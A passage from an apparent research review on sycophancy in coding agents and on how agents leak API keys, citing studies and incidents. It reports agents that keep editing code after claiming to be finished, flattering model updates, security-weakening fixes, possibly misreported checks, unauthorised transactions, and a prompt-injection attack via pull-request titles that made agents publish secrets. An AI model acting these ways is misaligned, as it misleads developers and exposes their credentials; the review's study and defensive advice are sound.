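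Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use a stricter measure and reach a more cautious conclusion. They separate the user's valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't a fault. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

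For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge. *Institutional AI* (2026) states the preference explanation more strongly, claiming that training itself creates an "approval-seeking" objective. These mixed results don't support such a general claim.

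Developers can also introduce the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write a judge's grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but under the instructions for "social harmony", the judge had to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. A small Llama model trained on the judge's scores agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases when the judge emphasised these values and 36.93% when it favoured their opposites. For "user compliance", the difference was 3.73 points. The effects were small but went in the same direction for all 20 values.

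### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update reached users on April 24 and 25. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

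The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which fits the preference explanation. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated these causes.

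The usual checks before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Its written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had trained a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

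### Developers' measurements in 2026

Developers now measure sycophancy before release, though mostly in conversation rather than in coding. Anthropic uses an automated audit tool called Petri, which scores a behaviour from 1 to 10 by frequency and severity, with lower scores being better. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a blog post about the model's system card, Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". As with GPT-4o, people noticed a problem that the overall scores didn't show. Anthropic produced both the scores and the testers' reports, so independent tests would be valuable.

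OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more relevant to coding agents. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on its employees' coding tasks and looked for misaligned behaviour, which it attributes mostly to overeagerness to complete the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. This is closer to the instruction-following explanation than to flattery, although an overeager agent may also do things nobody requested.

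### Ten requests to refactor

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does. It has no natural end, so it is a good test of whether an agent will decline further work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 small Java projects that left little to improve. Fifty were standard algorithms in a single file, and ten were highly graded student assignments with 16 to 34 files each. A language model played the developer and asked for more refactoring ten times in the same conversation, but it was not allowed to say what to change, or where, why or how.

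The researchers tested three GPT models in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code across 3,000 turns. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of them, or about 15%. Standard measures of complexity and code quality improved sharply after the first request but hardly at all after that. Later edits mostly added code and made classes more dependent on one another.

Six signals describe this behaviour:

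1. The amount of code changed before the agent first leaves the project alone for a turn, as a multiple of the project's original length.
2. The amount changed after that turn, on the same scale.
3. How often the agent edits the code in a turn where it also claims that no more work is needed.
4. How many classes, methods and similar elements the agent adds and later removes.
5. How many elements disappear and later return.
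6. How much of each turn's editing falls on elements that the agent had already changed in an earlier turn.

The table shows averages for the 50 algorithms.

| Model | First turn without an edit | Code changed before that turn | Edits despite a claim to be finished | Own additions later removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.41× | 24.3% | 3.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.22× | 36.0% | 2.38 |
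| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.52× | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Near 10 | 20.52× | 4.0% | 7.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Near 10 | 30.97× | 16.0% | 13.0 |

Opus was the first to stop editing, but its early refusal was of little use because it resumed on later requests. After its first turn without an edit, it changed 6.69 times the original amount of code, compared with 1.44 times for Sonnet and 0.40 times for GPT-5.5. This brought its total over all ten turns to about 16 times the original amount, compared with about 10 times each for Sonnet and GPT-5.5.

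Agents rarely restored deleted elements, doing so 1.32 times per project with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 times with each Claude model. Between 22.9% and 25.5% of the GPT models' edits were to elements they had already changed, compared with 12.78% for Sonnet and 3.74% for Opus. Because each model family ran in its own harness, the differences between GPT and Claude could come from the harness as well as the models.

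On the student assignments, the agents' changes before they first stopped amounted to 0.47 to 0.88 times the size of the original code. These projects were much longer, at roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines, so the changes still came to hundreds of lines. Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns where it claimed to be finished.

The percentages for claims of being finished need some caution. The researchers detected these claims by searching for key phrases, and their figures imply that the search flagged about 597 turns, of which about 167 contained edits. They counted those 167 turns as errors when they tested the search, but as contradictions in the third signal. Some may be real contradictions, but others could be turns in which the agent made a useful edit and then asked for a more specific goal.

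The low percentages for GPT models are also misleading. GPT-5.4 never left an algorithm unchanged before the tenth turn, so any earlier claim to be finished must have come with an edit. Its 16.0% probably reflects how rarely it made such claims. But the finding that agents resume editing doesn't depend on the search. In 378 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent explicitly declined to make changes, and the second signal shows that editing often resumed later.

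### Whether the user simply wants changes

One view is that the agents did what they were told. A developer who asks for changes ten times may well want them. Refactoring is partly a matter of taste, and the code belongs to the developer. A repeated request also suggests that the last result wasn't good enough.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of intellectual integrity. An agent that makes another edit would meet the third condition if it presented a pointless change as an improvement, but not if it honestly described the change as a matter of taste. By contrast, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants, who may "satisfy the letter of your instructions regardless of long-term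 consequences". That description would cover most of the later edits.

Jiang and colleagues varied three parts of the experiment, and they conclude that over-compliance persists in every case. The variations are less decisive than that:

- **Reasoning effort.** GPT-5.5 kept editing a binary search program at all five levels of effort. Higher effort led it to undo and redo more of its own work. This is evidence against ignorance as the main cause, but it comes from one model and one tiny program.
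- **Prompt style.** When the simulated developer gave concrete directions, as an experienced programmer would, the agents changed even more code before stopping. But carrying out a specific, legitimate direction is an agent's job, so this result supports the objection at least as much as it answers it.
- **Project size.** Agents also kept editing large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, sometimes changing thousands of lines in one turn. Projects of that size nearly always have something worth improving, so continued editing isn't clearly a mistake.

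The best answer to the objection is in the main experiment. The developer never gave a goal, quality had stopped improving, and the agents sometimes declined, then gave in to a request that added nothing new. Even a developer entitled to endless changes would be better served if the agent asked what they want. The agents were able to ask this, and did so in 275 of the 454 turns in which they made no edit.

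The experiment represents a bad case rather than a typical one, because Jiang and colleagues simulated a novice who can't tell when to stop. They also didn't check whether the final programs still worked.

### Which explanation fits

The Claude models often recognised that the code needed no more work, or at least said so, and later edited it anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain their refactoring results. It could still explain GPT-5.4's results, because that model rarely said the code needed no more work.

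Preference training and instruction training are harder to separate, since both would lead an agent to keep editing. The simulated developer never praised the code or gave an opinion on it, so the agents had little to agree with. This fits the instruction-following explanation somewhat better, but a person rating the conversation might also have preferred an agent that made an edit. The refusals also rule out the strongest form of the instruction-following explanation, in which training leaves an agent no room to decline.

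Training tasks may be part of the cause. If developers build them from real bug fixes, as the Qwen Team does, every task requires an edit, so leaving the code alone never earns a reward. Pass/fail scoring rewards guessing in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues only compared finished products, so they couldn't test whether training tasks contribute.

### Remedies in training

Some evidence suggests that changing what the reward model prefers can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The answers they selected using these scores were consistently less sycophantic than those they selected without the request.

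A better reward model can greatly reduce sycophancy, but it can only reinforce good answers that the model produces. In one test, a version of Claude 1.3 that had been told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The original reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred the truth still did so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the answers in those cases corrected the user.

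Adjusting the judge's instructions had a much smaller effect in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Judges that favoured the opposites of supportiveness and similar values lowered inappropriate agreement by about one point compared with a neutral judge. Jiang and colleagues suggest penalising coding agents for excess edits and rewarding them for stopping at the right time, but haven't tested either.

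### Remedies in the prompt

A system prompt can give a model explicit permission to disagree. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used such a prompt as a control condition, telling the model to correct mistakes clearly and to keep its position under pressure if it believes it is right. OpenAI reports that its emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update, but it restored the old model a day later and published no separate measurement of the prompt's effect.

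There is better evidence for rules that specify exactly when an agent should pause. In tests of simulated office work, OpenAI gave its models a policy listing the actions that need the user's approval. With the policy, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol runs that had a harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra improved only from 3.4% to 3.0% overall because it had less room to improve. These results weaken the claim in *Institutional AI* that this kind of problem needs new training objectives rather than better instructions, although asking for approval isn't the same as disagreeing.

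Information about the user in the prompt can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that a short profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The researchers didn't test coding, but a developer who wants an independent opinion could reasonably ask for it in a session without stored personal details.

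A developer can try to prevent needless refactoring by stating in the request when to stop. For example, a developer with a working "summarise" button might write, "Tidy this file once. Change only duplicated code and unclear names. If you find neither, leave the file alone and tell me." Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a request, so its benefit is a guess. Asking only once is safer, because most of the measured improvement came from the first turn and a single request doesn't rely on the agent to leave good code alone.

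Developers can also check the edits themselves, using only the project's version history for the first two signals. Jiang and colleagues further propose running the old and new versions on the same inputs and checking whether the edit improved any measure of quality. If neither the program's behaviour nor its quality has changed, the developer has little reason to accept the edit.

### Objecting to correct instructions

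An agent can also strongly challenge a valid claim, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call "inappropriate pushback". Their main score doesn't count this error, and their test set contains only claims that are false, contested or impossible to verify. A model that challenged every user would therefore get a very high score.

Because developers are usually right, even a low rate of mistaken objections can be a nuisance. Let $c$ be the share of instructions that are correct, $f$ the chance that the agent objects to a correct one, and $h$ the chance that it objects to a wrong one. The share of objections that are mistaken is

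$$\frac{cf}{cf+(1-c)h}$$

If 90% of instructions are correct and the agent objects to 10% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, about 53% of its objections are mistaken. A developer who sees this may start to ignore all of its objections.

The refactoring study has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues would have accepted an agent that declined the first request, but that agent would have missed the one round of edits that clearly improved the code. A mistaken objection takes only a few seconds of the developer's time if the agent states its doubt in a sentence and then carries out a harmless instruction. If the agent refuses, the developer has to argue with it before any work gets done, so refusal makes more sense when the action would be hard to undo.

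## API keys placed in frontend code

A *secret* is a credential, such as a private API key or a password, that gives access to whoever holds it. If the agent puts the text API's key in the *frontend*, the part of the site that runs in visitors' browsers, any visitor can copy it. Deleting the key from the page later doesn't remove those copies.

### Why everything in a bundle is public

A browser can only run code it has received. Build tools usually combine a site's JavaScript into a *bundle*, a compiled file that the site sends to every visitor. The tools shorten names and remove line breaks, which makes the bundle hard to read, but they leave text values such as keys intact. Anyone can search the bundle with the browser's developer tools.

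Disguising the key doesn't help, because the bundle must also contain the code that recovers it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a project whose instruction file told the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a step or two. The agent did so, and the key was exposed. A better disguise would fail too, because the browser has to send the real key with each request, and its developer tools show the request.

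Leaked keys are a problem across the web. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the home pages of about 10 million sites, as recorded in September 2025, for keys to 14 services. They tested the keys with each service and found 1,748 that still worked, including 277 for the payment company Stripe and 181 for OpenAI. These keys appeared on 9,804 sites, many of which leaked the same key through a shared third-party script. The true total is probably higher, because the team checked only 14 services.

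JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles. The paper's abstract describes these keys as appearing "exclusively" in bundles, but the researchers identified bundles by the markers build tools leave and didn't search the sites' source code, so some of the keys could also have been in the source. The study also doesn't attribute any of the leaks to AI. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, and some had been public for five years, longer than coding agents have been in use.

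### How a key in an environment file reaches the bundle

Developers usually keep keys out of the code by storing them in an *environment file*, often named `.env`. A server can read this file, but a browser can't, so the build tool copies some of its values into the bundle. Many tools choose which values to copy by the start of the variable's name. Vite, a popular build tool, copies variables that begin with `VITE_`, and the web framework Next.js copies those that begin with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. Suppose the file for the "summarise" button contains two lines:

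```
TEXT_API_KEY=example-key-123
VITE_TEXT_API_KEY=example-key-123
```

If the browser code refers to the second variable, Vite replaces the reference with the text `example-key-123`, and the key becomes public. The first variable stays on the server. Ignoring `.env` in version control keeps the file out of the project's shared history but doesn't change what Vite copies into the browser code.

Adding the `VITE_` prefix to a key's name can look like a bug fix. Browser code that refers to `TEXT_API_KEY` gets no value, so the request fails. Renaming the key `VITE_TEXT_API_KEY` makes the request work but also publishes the key. People make this mistake without an agent too. One site owner told Demir and colleagues that a server-only token had been referenced as `PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN`, which put it in a public script.

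Of the 40 owners who explained their leaks, eight blamed the bundling process. In one case, a plugin copied every environment variable into the bundle, even those the browser code didn't use. A value can therefore leak even if its variable name lacks the prefix.

### The "summarise" button in code

The unsafe version calls the paid API directly from the visitor's browser:

```js
// Runs in the browser
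async function fetchSummary(text) {
  const response = await fetch("https://api.text.example/summaries", {
    method: "POST",
    headers: {
      "Authorization": `Bearer ${import.meta.env.VITE_TEXT_API_KEY}`,
      "Content-Type": "application/json"
    },
    body: JSON.stringify({ text })
  });
  return (await response.json()).summary;
}
```

This code passes a functional test that clicks the button and checks that a summary appears. It can also pass tests with short, long and foreign-language articles. These tests check what the user sees, which a leaked key doesn't change. The code might fail if the provider blocks requests from web pages, but many providers allow them.

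A test for the leak has to examine the finished files. After building the site, the developer can search the output folder for the key's value:

```
grep -rF "$TEXT_API_KEY" dist/
```

This search should find nothing, but a clean result isn't conclusive because the search could miss encoded credentials. In the web-wide study, 67% of exposed credentials appeared as plain text and the rest were in simple encodings.

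In the correct version, the browser sends only the article's identifier to the developer's own server. The server holds the key and calls the API:

```js
// Runs on the server
app.post("/api/summarise", requireLogin, limitPerUser, async (req, res) => {
  const article = await findArticle(req.body.articleId);
  if (!article) return res.sendStatus(404);

  const response = await fetch("https://api.text.example/summaries", {
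    method: "POST",
    headers: {
      "Authorization": `Bearer ${process.env.TEXT_API_KEY}`,
      "Content-Type": "application/json"
    },
    body: JSON.stringify({ text: article.text })
  });
  if (!response.ok) return res.sendStatus(502);
  res.json({ summary: (await response.json()).summary });
});
```

The developer has to supply `requireLogin`, which rejects visitors who haven't signed in, and `limitPerUser`, which counts each user's requests. Without them, the key would stay hidden, but a stranger could still spend the developer's money by calling `/api/summarise` thousands of times. If a summary costs one cent and the limit is 20 a day, one account can cost the developer at most 20 cents a day. Someone could register many accounts, so a limit on total spending also makes sense. Looking up the article on the server stops people from using the button to summarise their own documents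 for free.

A news site that doesn't want to require a login could store the first summary of each article and show it to everyone, so that the number of paid requests depends on the number of articles.

If the unsafe version has already been online, the developer also has to revoke the old key. Many site owners skip this step. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues began notifying site owners, the number of exposed credentials had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%.

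### When a public key is harmless

Some keys are meant to be in the bundle. A *publishable key* identifies a project to a service but shouldn't grant any special access by itself. Stripe, for example, issues publishable keys that begin with `pk_` and secret keys that begin with `sk_`.

Supabase, a service that hosts databases, also issues publishable keys. They let the browser query the database directly, so the database itself has to determine what each visitor can see. It does this with *row-level security*, a set of rules that PostgreSQL, the underlying database software, applies to each row of a table. The following rule lets signed-in users read only their own messages:

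```sql
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "Read own messages" on messages
for select using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

A stranger who copies the publishable key and queries the stored messages gets nothing if row-level security is on with no other rules, but can get everyone's messages if it is off. The table compares these cases.

| Key in the bundle | Access rules | What a stranger can do |
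|---|---|---|
| Secret key for the text API | None that distinguish the stranger from the developer | Run up charges on the developer's account |
| Publishable database key | Correct rules on every table | Only what the rules allow any visitor to do |
| Publishable database key | None | Read and possibly change all the data |
| Administrator key for the database | The key bypasses them | Read and change all the data |

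If a database has no access rules, an agent doesn't fix the problem by moving the publishable key to the server, because anyone who has already copied the key can still query the database. An agent is also wrong to warn that every visible key is a leak, because the risk depends on what a stranger could do with the key.

Owners sometimes misjudge what an exposed key can do. A firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that an exposed GitHub credential could only read public projects, but on checking found that it had full access. Another company made a defensible decision to publish a key that could only add records to one data stream. The key wasn't harmless, since strangers could submit junk data or drive up the company's costs, but the company accepted those risks and monitored the stream for them.

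### The Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its founder said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI had built it from his technical vision. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how researchers found a Supabase address and publishable key in the site's JavaScript within minutes. They used the key to request a few records from the table of agents, and the database returned the agents' private login tokens. With row-level security, it should have returned an empty list or an error.

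The database exposed about 1.5 million tokens, each of which would have let a stranger take over an agent's account. It also contained tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations included working credentials for other services in plain text, such as OpenAI keys, so the missing rules also endangered accounts outside Moltbook. The researchers could also change data, which they proved by editing a live post.

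Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31. Moltbook secured three tables by 23:29 and several more by 00:13, but strangers could still edit posts until 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00. Wiz traces the incident to a single configuration setting, but Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes because each table required suitable rules for both reading and writing.

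The largely AI-written app went live without basic access rules, but Wiz doesn't describe the founder's prompts or name the coding tool. The agent might have omitted the rules, or somebody might have turned them off to get a feature working. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 that describes a similar problem in sites generated by Lovable, an AI app builder. The sites' databases had inadequate row-level rules, which let strangers read or change user data without signing in.

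### How often generated code contains credentials

Two studies from May 2026 counted *hard-coded* credentials, meaning those written directly into the code. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models complete ten security-sensitive pieces of code in each of four languages. Each model did every task ten times, producing 500 samples per language. The range in the middle column is across the five models.

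| Language | Samples with at least one weakness | Hard-coded credentials as a share of weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 52–81% | 7.2% |
| JavaScript | 83–90% | 17.7% |
| Go | 40–59% | 18.5% |
| Java | 70–87% | 27.8% |

The last column gives credentials as a share of all detected weaknesses, so the 27.8% for Java is not the share of Java programs that contained one. The figure also depends on how many other weaknesses the code had. Go has a slightly higher share than JavaScript, for example, although far fewer of its samples had any weakness.

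*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found 82 hard-coded credentials in 567 Python snippets, 81 from each of seven tools. That is about 14 credentials per 100 snippets, but the share of affected snippets may be below 14% because one snippet can contain several credentials. Google's Gemini wrote 24 of the credentials, IBM's watsonx wrote 21, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote none. The tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old.

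Both studies mostly concern code that runs on a server, where visitors can't immediately see a hard-coded password. Many of the credentials in the first study were placeholders such as "your_mysql_password", which leak nothing until a developer replaces them with real passwords in the code. These figures show that models often write credentials into code, but they don't measure how often agents publish working keys in a frontend.

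Deng and colleagues randomly selected 200 publicly deployed web apps from projects in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the apps (91%) had at least one. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The count covers every kind of vulnerability, and the study had no comparison group of apps written by people. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports a scan of seven early products in which exposed credentials, unsafe input handling and insecure file operations made up over 70% of the findings.

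*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) summarises two benchmarks from 2025 in which AI-generated code often passed functional tests but was insecure. On BaxBench's 392 server-side tasks, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In SusVibes, a coding agent produced working solutions for 61% of 200 tasks but secure ones for only 10.5%, so at most about one in six working solutions was secure.

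### What causes the leaks

The most popular explanation is that models learn to write insecure code from tutorials and sample code, which often include a key or password directly because that is the shortest way to show how a function works. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that the many credentials in public projects could have influenced the models. The placeholder passwords look like sample code, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't trace any of them to the training data.

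The same study has some indirect evidence that training examples affect how secure a model's code is. Further training on secure code reduced a severity-weighted count of weaknesses by 76% to 83%, depending on the model. However, the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten tasks used in the test, so the improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

Andročec found more direct evidence that requests which mention only function lead to insecure code. In the study, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 built six web applications twice, first from a prompt that described only what the application should do, and then from one that added a general list of security requirements. With the first prompt, two of the applications had critical flaws, both caused by hard-coded secrets. A stranger could forge a login token for any user in one application and an administrator's session in the other.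 The versions of these two applications built with the security requirements didn't have these flaws.

The benchmark results show that insecure code can pass functional tests. Pass/fail rewards may also teach agents to write insecure code, but this is an inference, because none of these studies compared agents trained with and without security tests.

Users sometimes cause the leak by giving the agent insecure instructions. Deng and colleagues attributed nine of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to such instructions, including the one about the Caesar cipher. This is probably an undercount, because they could identify an insecure instruction only if someone had left it in the project. They didn't measure how often users paste a key into the conversation and ask the agent to make it work. Some owners of ordinary websites have made a similar mistake by entering a secret Stripe key in a field meant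 for the publishable one.

Deng and colleagues also found two causes not on the usual list. They attributed 174 vulnerabilities (14.7%) to designs meant for a quick demonstration. One app stored users' access tokens in the browser in Base64, which anyone can decode, with a comment that this was "for demo". They attributed another 100 (8.4%) to fixes that restored a function by weakening security, such as a login route with a hard-coded password that bypassed an authentication error. Adding `VITE_` to a secret's name would be the same kind of fix. The researchers inferred these causes from code, comments and version history, so the percentages are informed judgements.

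### Whether security instructions help

In Andročec's experiment, the security requirements reduced the number of confirmed flaws from 51 to 24, and the number rated high or critical from 13 to zero. All six applications improved, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if the requirements had no effect. But each prompt was run only once per application, and one person wrote the prompts and judged the flaws, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

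In SusVibes, however, hints about possible vulnerabilities did little to make the agent's code more secure. Andročec suggests that a full list of requirements may work better than a brief hint, but the two studies also used very different tasks.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The table shows the average reduction in their severity-weighted count and the range across the five models.

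| Prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with an instruction not to imitate it | 9–34% |
| A fixed security checklist | 40–50% |
| Security instructions written by the model itself | 53–69% |

Showing the model insecure code sometimes made its output less secure. In JavaScript, it increased the number of samples with a weakness by an average of 5.6%. The checklist reduced hard-coded credentials by no more than 50%, perhaps partly because it had a general rule against making private information visible but none specifically against putting credentials in the code.

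Andročec's list was more specific. It told the agent to read all secrets from the environment and never hard-code them. Even this could fail in a frontend, because `VITE_TEXT_API_KEY` comes from the environment and still ends up in the bundle. The experiment didn't test that trap. An instruction for the "summarise" button should therefore specify where the key may be used, for example:

"Call the text API only from the server. Don't put its key in browser code or in any variable that the build tool copies there. Require a login, limit each user to 20 summaries a day, and search the built files for the key before you finish."

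None of these studies tested this wording. Deng and colleagues report that careful prompts and security-focused harnesses reduced vulnerabilities but didn't eliminate them. An agent can report a search it never ran, so the developer should repeat the search before the site goes live. If the site uses a publishable database key, the developer should also query each table without signing in to confirm that private data isn't returned.

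## Other ways agents expose secrets

An agent can commit a key to a repository, which stores the project's files and their full version history. If the agent reads a file containing a key, or the user pastes one into the prompt, the key can pass to the provider's servers and to logs. A model can also reproduce a stranger's key from its training data.

### Keys committed to public repositories

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public projects on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew faster, by about 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian sells software that detects secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

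GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that Claude Code co-authored, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Both percentages roughly equal the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, so they may count secrets per 100 commits, in which case one commit with ten keys counts ten times.

GitGuardian's monthly figures are hard to reconcile with the yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 secrets per 1,000 commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 per 1,000, about 2.4 times the human rate, and by December had fallen to 13, the same as the human rate. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month. December had 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so the average should be at most about 26 per 1,000, twice the human rate. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy.

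Several things other than the agent could explain the gap:

- **Commit size.** From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. If every line were equally likely to contain a secret, this alone would double the rate per commit. GitGuardian writes in one place that the sizes evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code's commits stayed larger. If they stayed larger, they had fewer secrets per line than human commits in December.
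- **User experience.** Of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025, 54% made their first commit that year, according to GitGuardian. Its press release suggests that less experienced developers may ignore an agent's warnings or tell it to include a key. It gives no leak rates by experience.
- **Project type.** A new app that connects to five paid services has more keys to leak than an old sorting library. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% in 2025, to about 1.28 million, and people who build with these services may also be more likely to use a coding agent.

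GitGuardian identifies Claude's commits by a line in the commit message that credits Claude as co-author. A commit without that line can count as human even if an agent wrote all of it, so the comparison could understate a real difference.

GitGuardian connects the fall in the rate with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But commits co-authored by Claude Code rose from 22 in January to over two million in December, so its users and their projects must have changed too. A fairer test would compare secrets per line for the same developers on similar projects, with and without an agent. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets more often for part of 2025, but the figures don't show that Claude Code was the cause. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap on the tool alone, since a person decides what to accept and publish.

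### Keys in the agent's own configuration files

Agents' settings files can also contain keys. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some of the others may also work, because many kinds of key have no automatic validity check. Some official setup guides contribute to the problem by showing the user's key typed directly into the configuration file.

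A key can also leak through Claude Code's list of approved commands. Suppose the agent tests the text API for the "summarise" button with a command that includes the key, and the developer chooses "allow always". Claude Code saves the exact command, including the key, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the developer publishes the project as an npm package, the package can include this file.

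Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages, 428 of which contained the settings file. Credentials appeared in 33 copies of the file, about one in 13. These copies were in 30 packages, or about one in 1,500 of those scanned. The credentials included tokens for publishing to npm, which would let a stranger release new versions of the owner's packages, but also some passwords for test accounts. The developer Jim Christian (2026) reports in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* that 37 approved commands in his own settings contained credentials, six of which needed immediate replacement.

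In January 2026, the personal agent OpenClaw (then called Moltbot) suddenly became popular. Within days, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users had made public. One was a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

### From an environment file to the provider's servers

A key can leave the developer's machine even if nobody publishes anything. For example, if the text API rejects a request from the "summarise" button, the agent may print the `.env` file to check for the key.

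1. The harness adds the file's contents, including the key, to the history.
2. Later requests to the model provider include that history. If the agent reads the file at step 5 of a 40-step run, up to 35 requests contain the key.
3. The harness may also save the trajectory on disk, as Claude Code does.
4. If the agent then adds a line to the server code that prints each request for debugging, the key also goes into the server's log. When the agent reads the log, the key enters the prompt again.

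Compression may later remove the key from the prompt, but the earlier copies remain. Xia and Park (2026) note in *SlotGuard* that providers may keep, log or cache what they receive, and that some consumer services train on it unless the user opts out. A copy on a provider's server is much less serious than one on a public web page, but the developer no longer controls who can see the key or for how long.

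An agent can expose a secret without opening a file of secrets. In an example from Xia and Park, a command that lists running programs also printed the full command that had started an experiment, which contained an Azure OpenAI key. A scanner that searches only for text like `api_key=` would have missed the key.

Programs also inherit *environment variables*, named values that the system passes to them when they start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested how four coding agents treat a file of rules. The researcher's test harness left keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment, although no agent needed more than one.

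Debugging output is a common cause of leaks in skills, which can contain scripts as well as instructions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills contained 1,371 problems, and 73.5% of these were statements that printed a credential. In an ordinary program, such a statement shows the credential to the developer, but an agent's harness captures the printed text and puts it in the prompt.

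Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the cases where a skill had a credential written into its code. They conclude that code generators spread insecure habits. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing what share of skills without such credentials show the same signs. On a marketplace for AI agents, that share could be just as high.

An attacker who can get text in front of an agent may also be able to obtain a key in its prompt or environment. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which an attacker used a specially written pull-request title to take over several coding agents on build servers. The agents then published the repositories' secrets through the code-hosting site. Unlike the leaks above, this was an attack, but it depended on the agents having access to the secrets.

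### Keys that users paste into conversations

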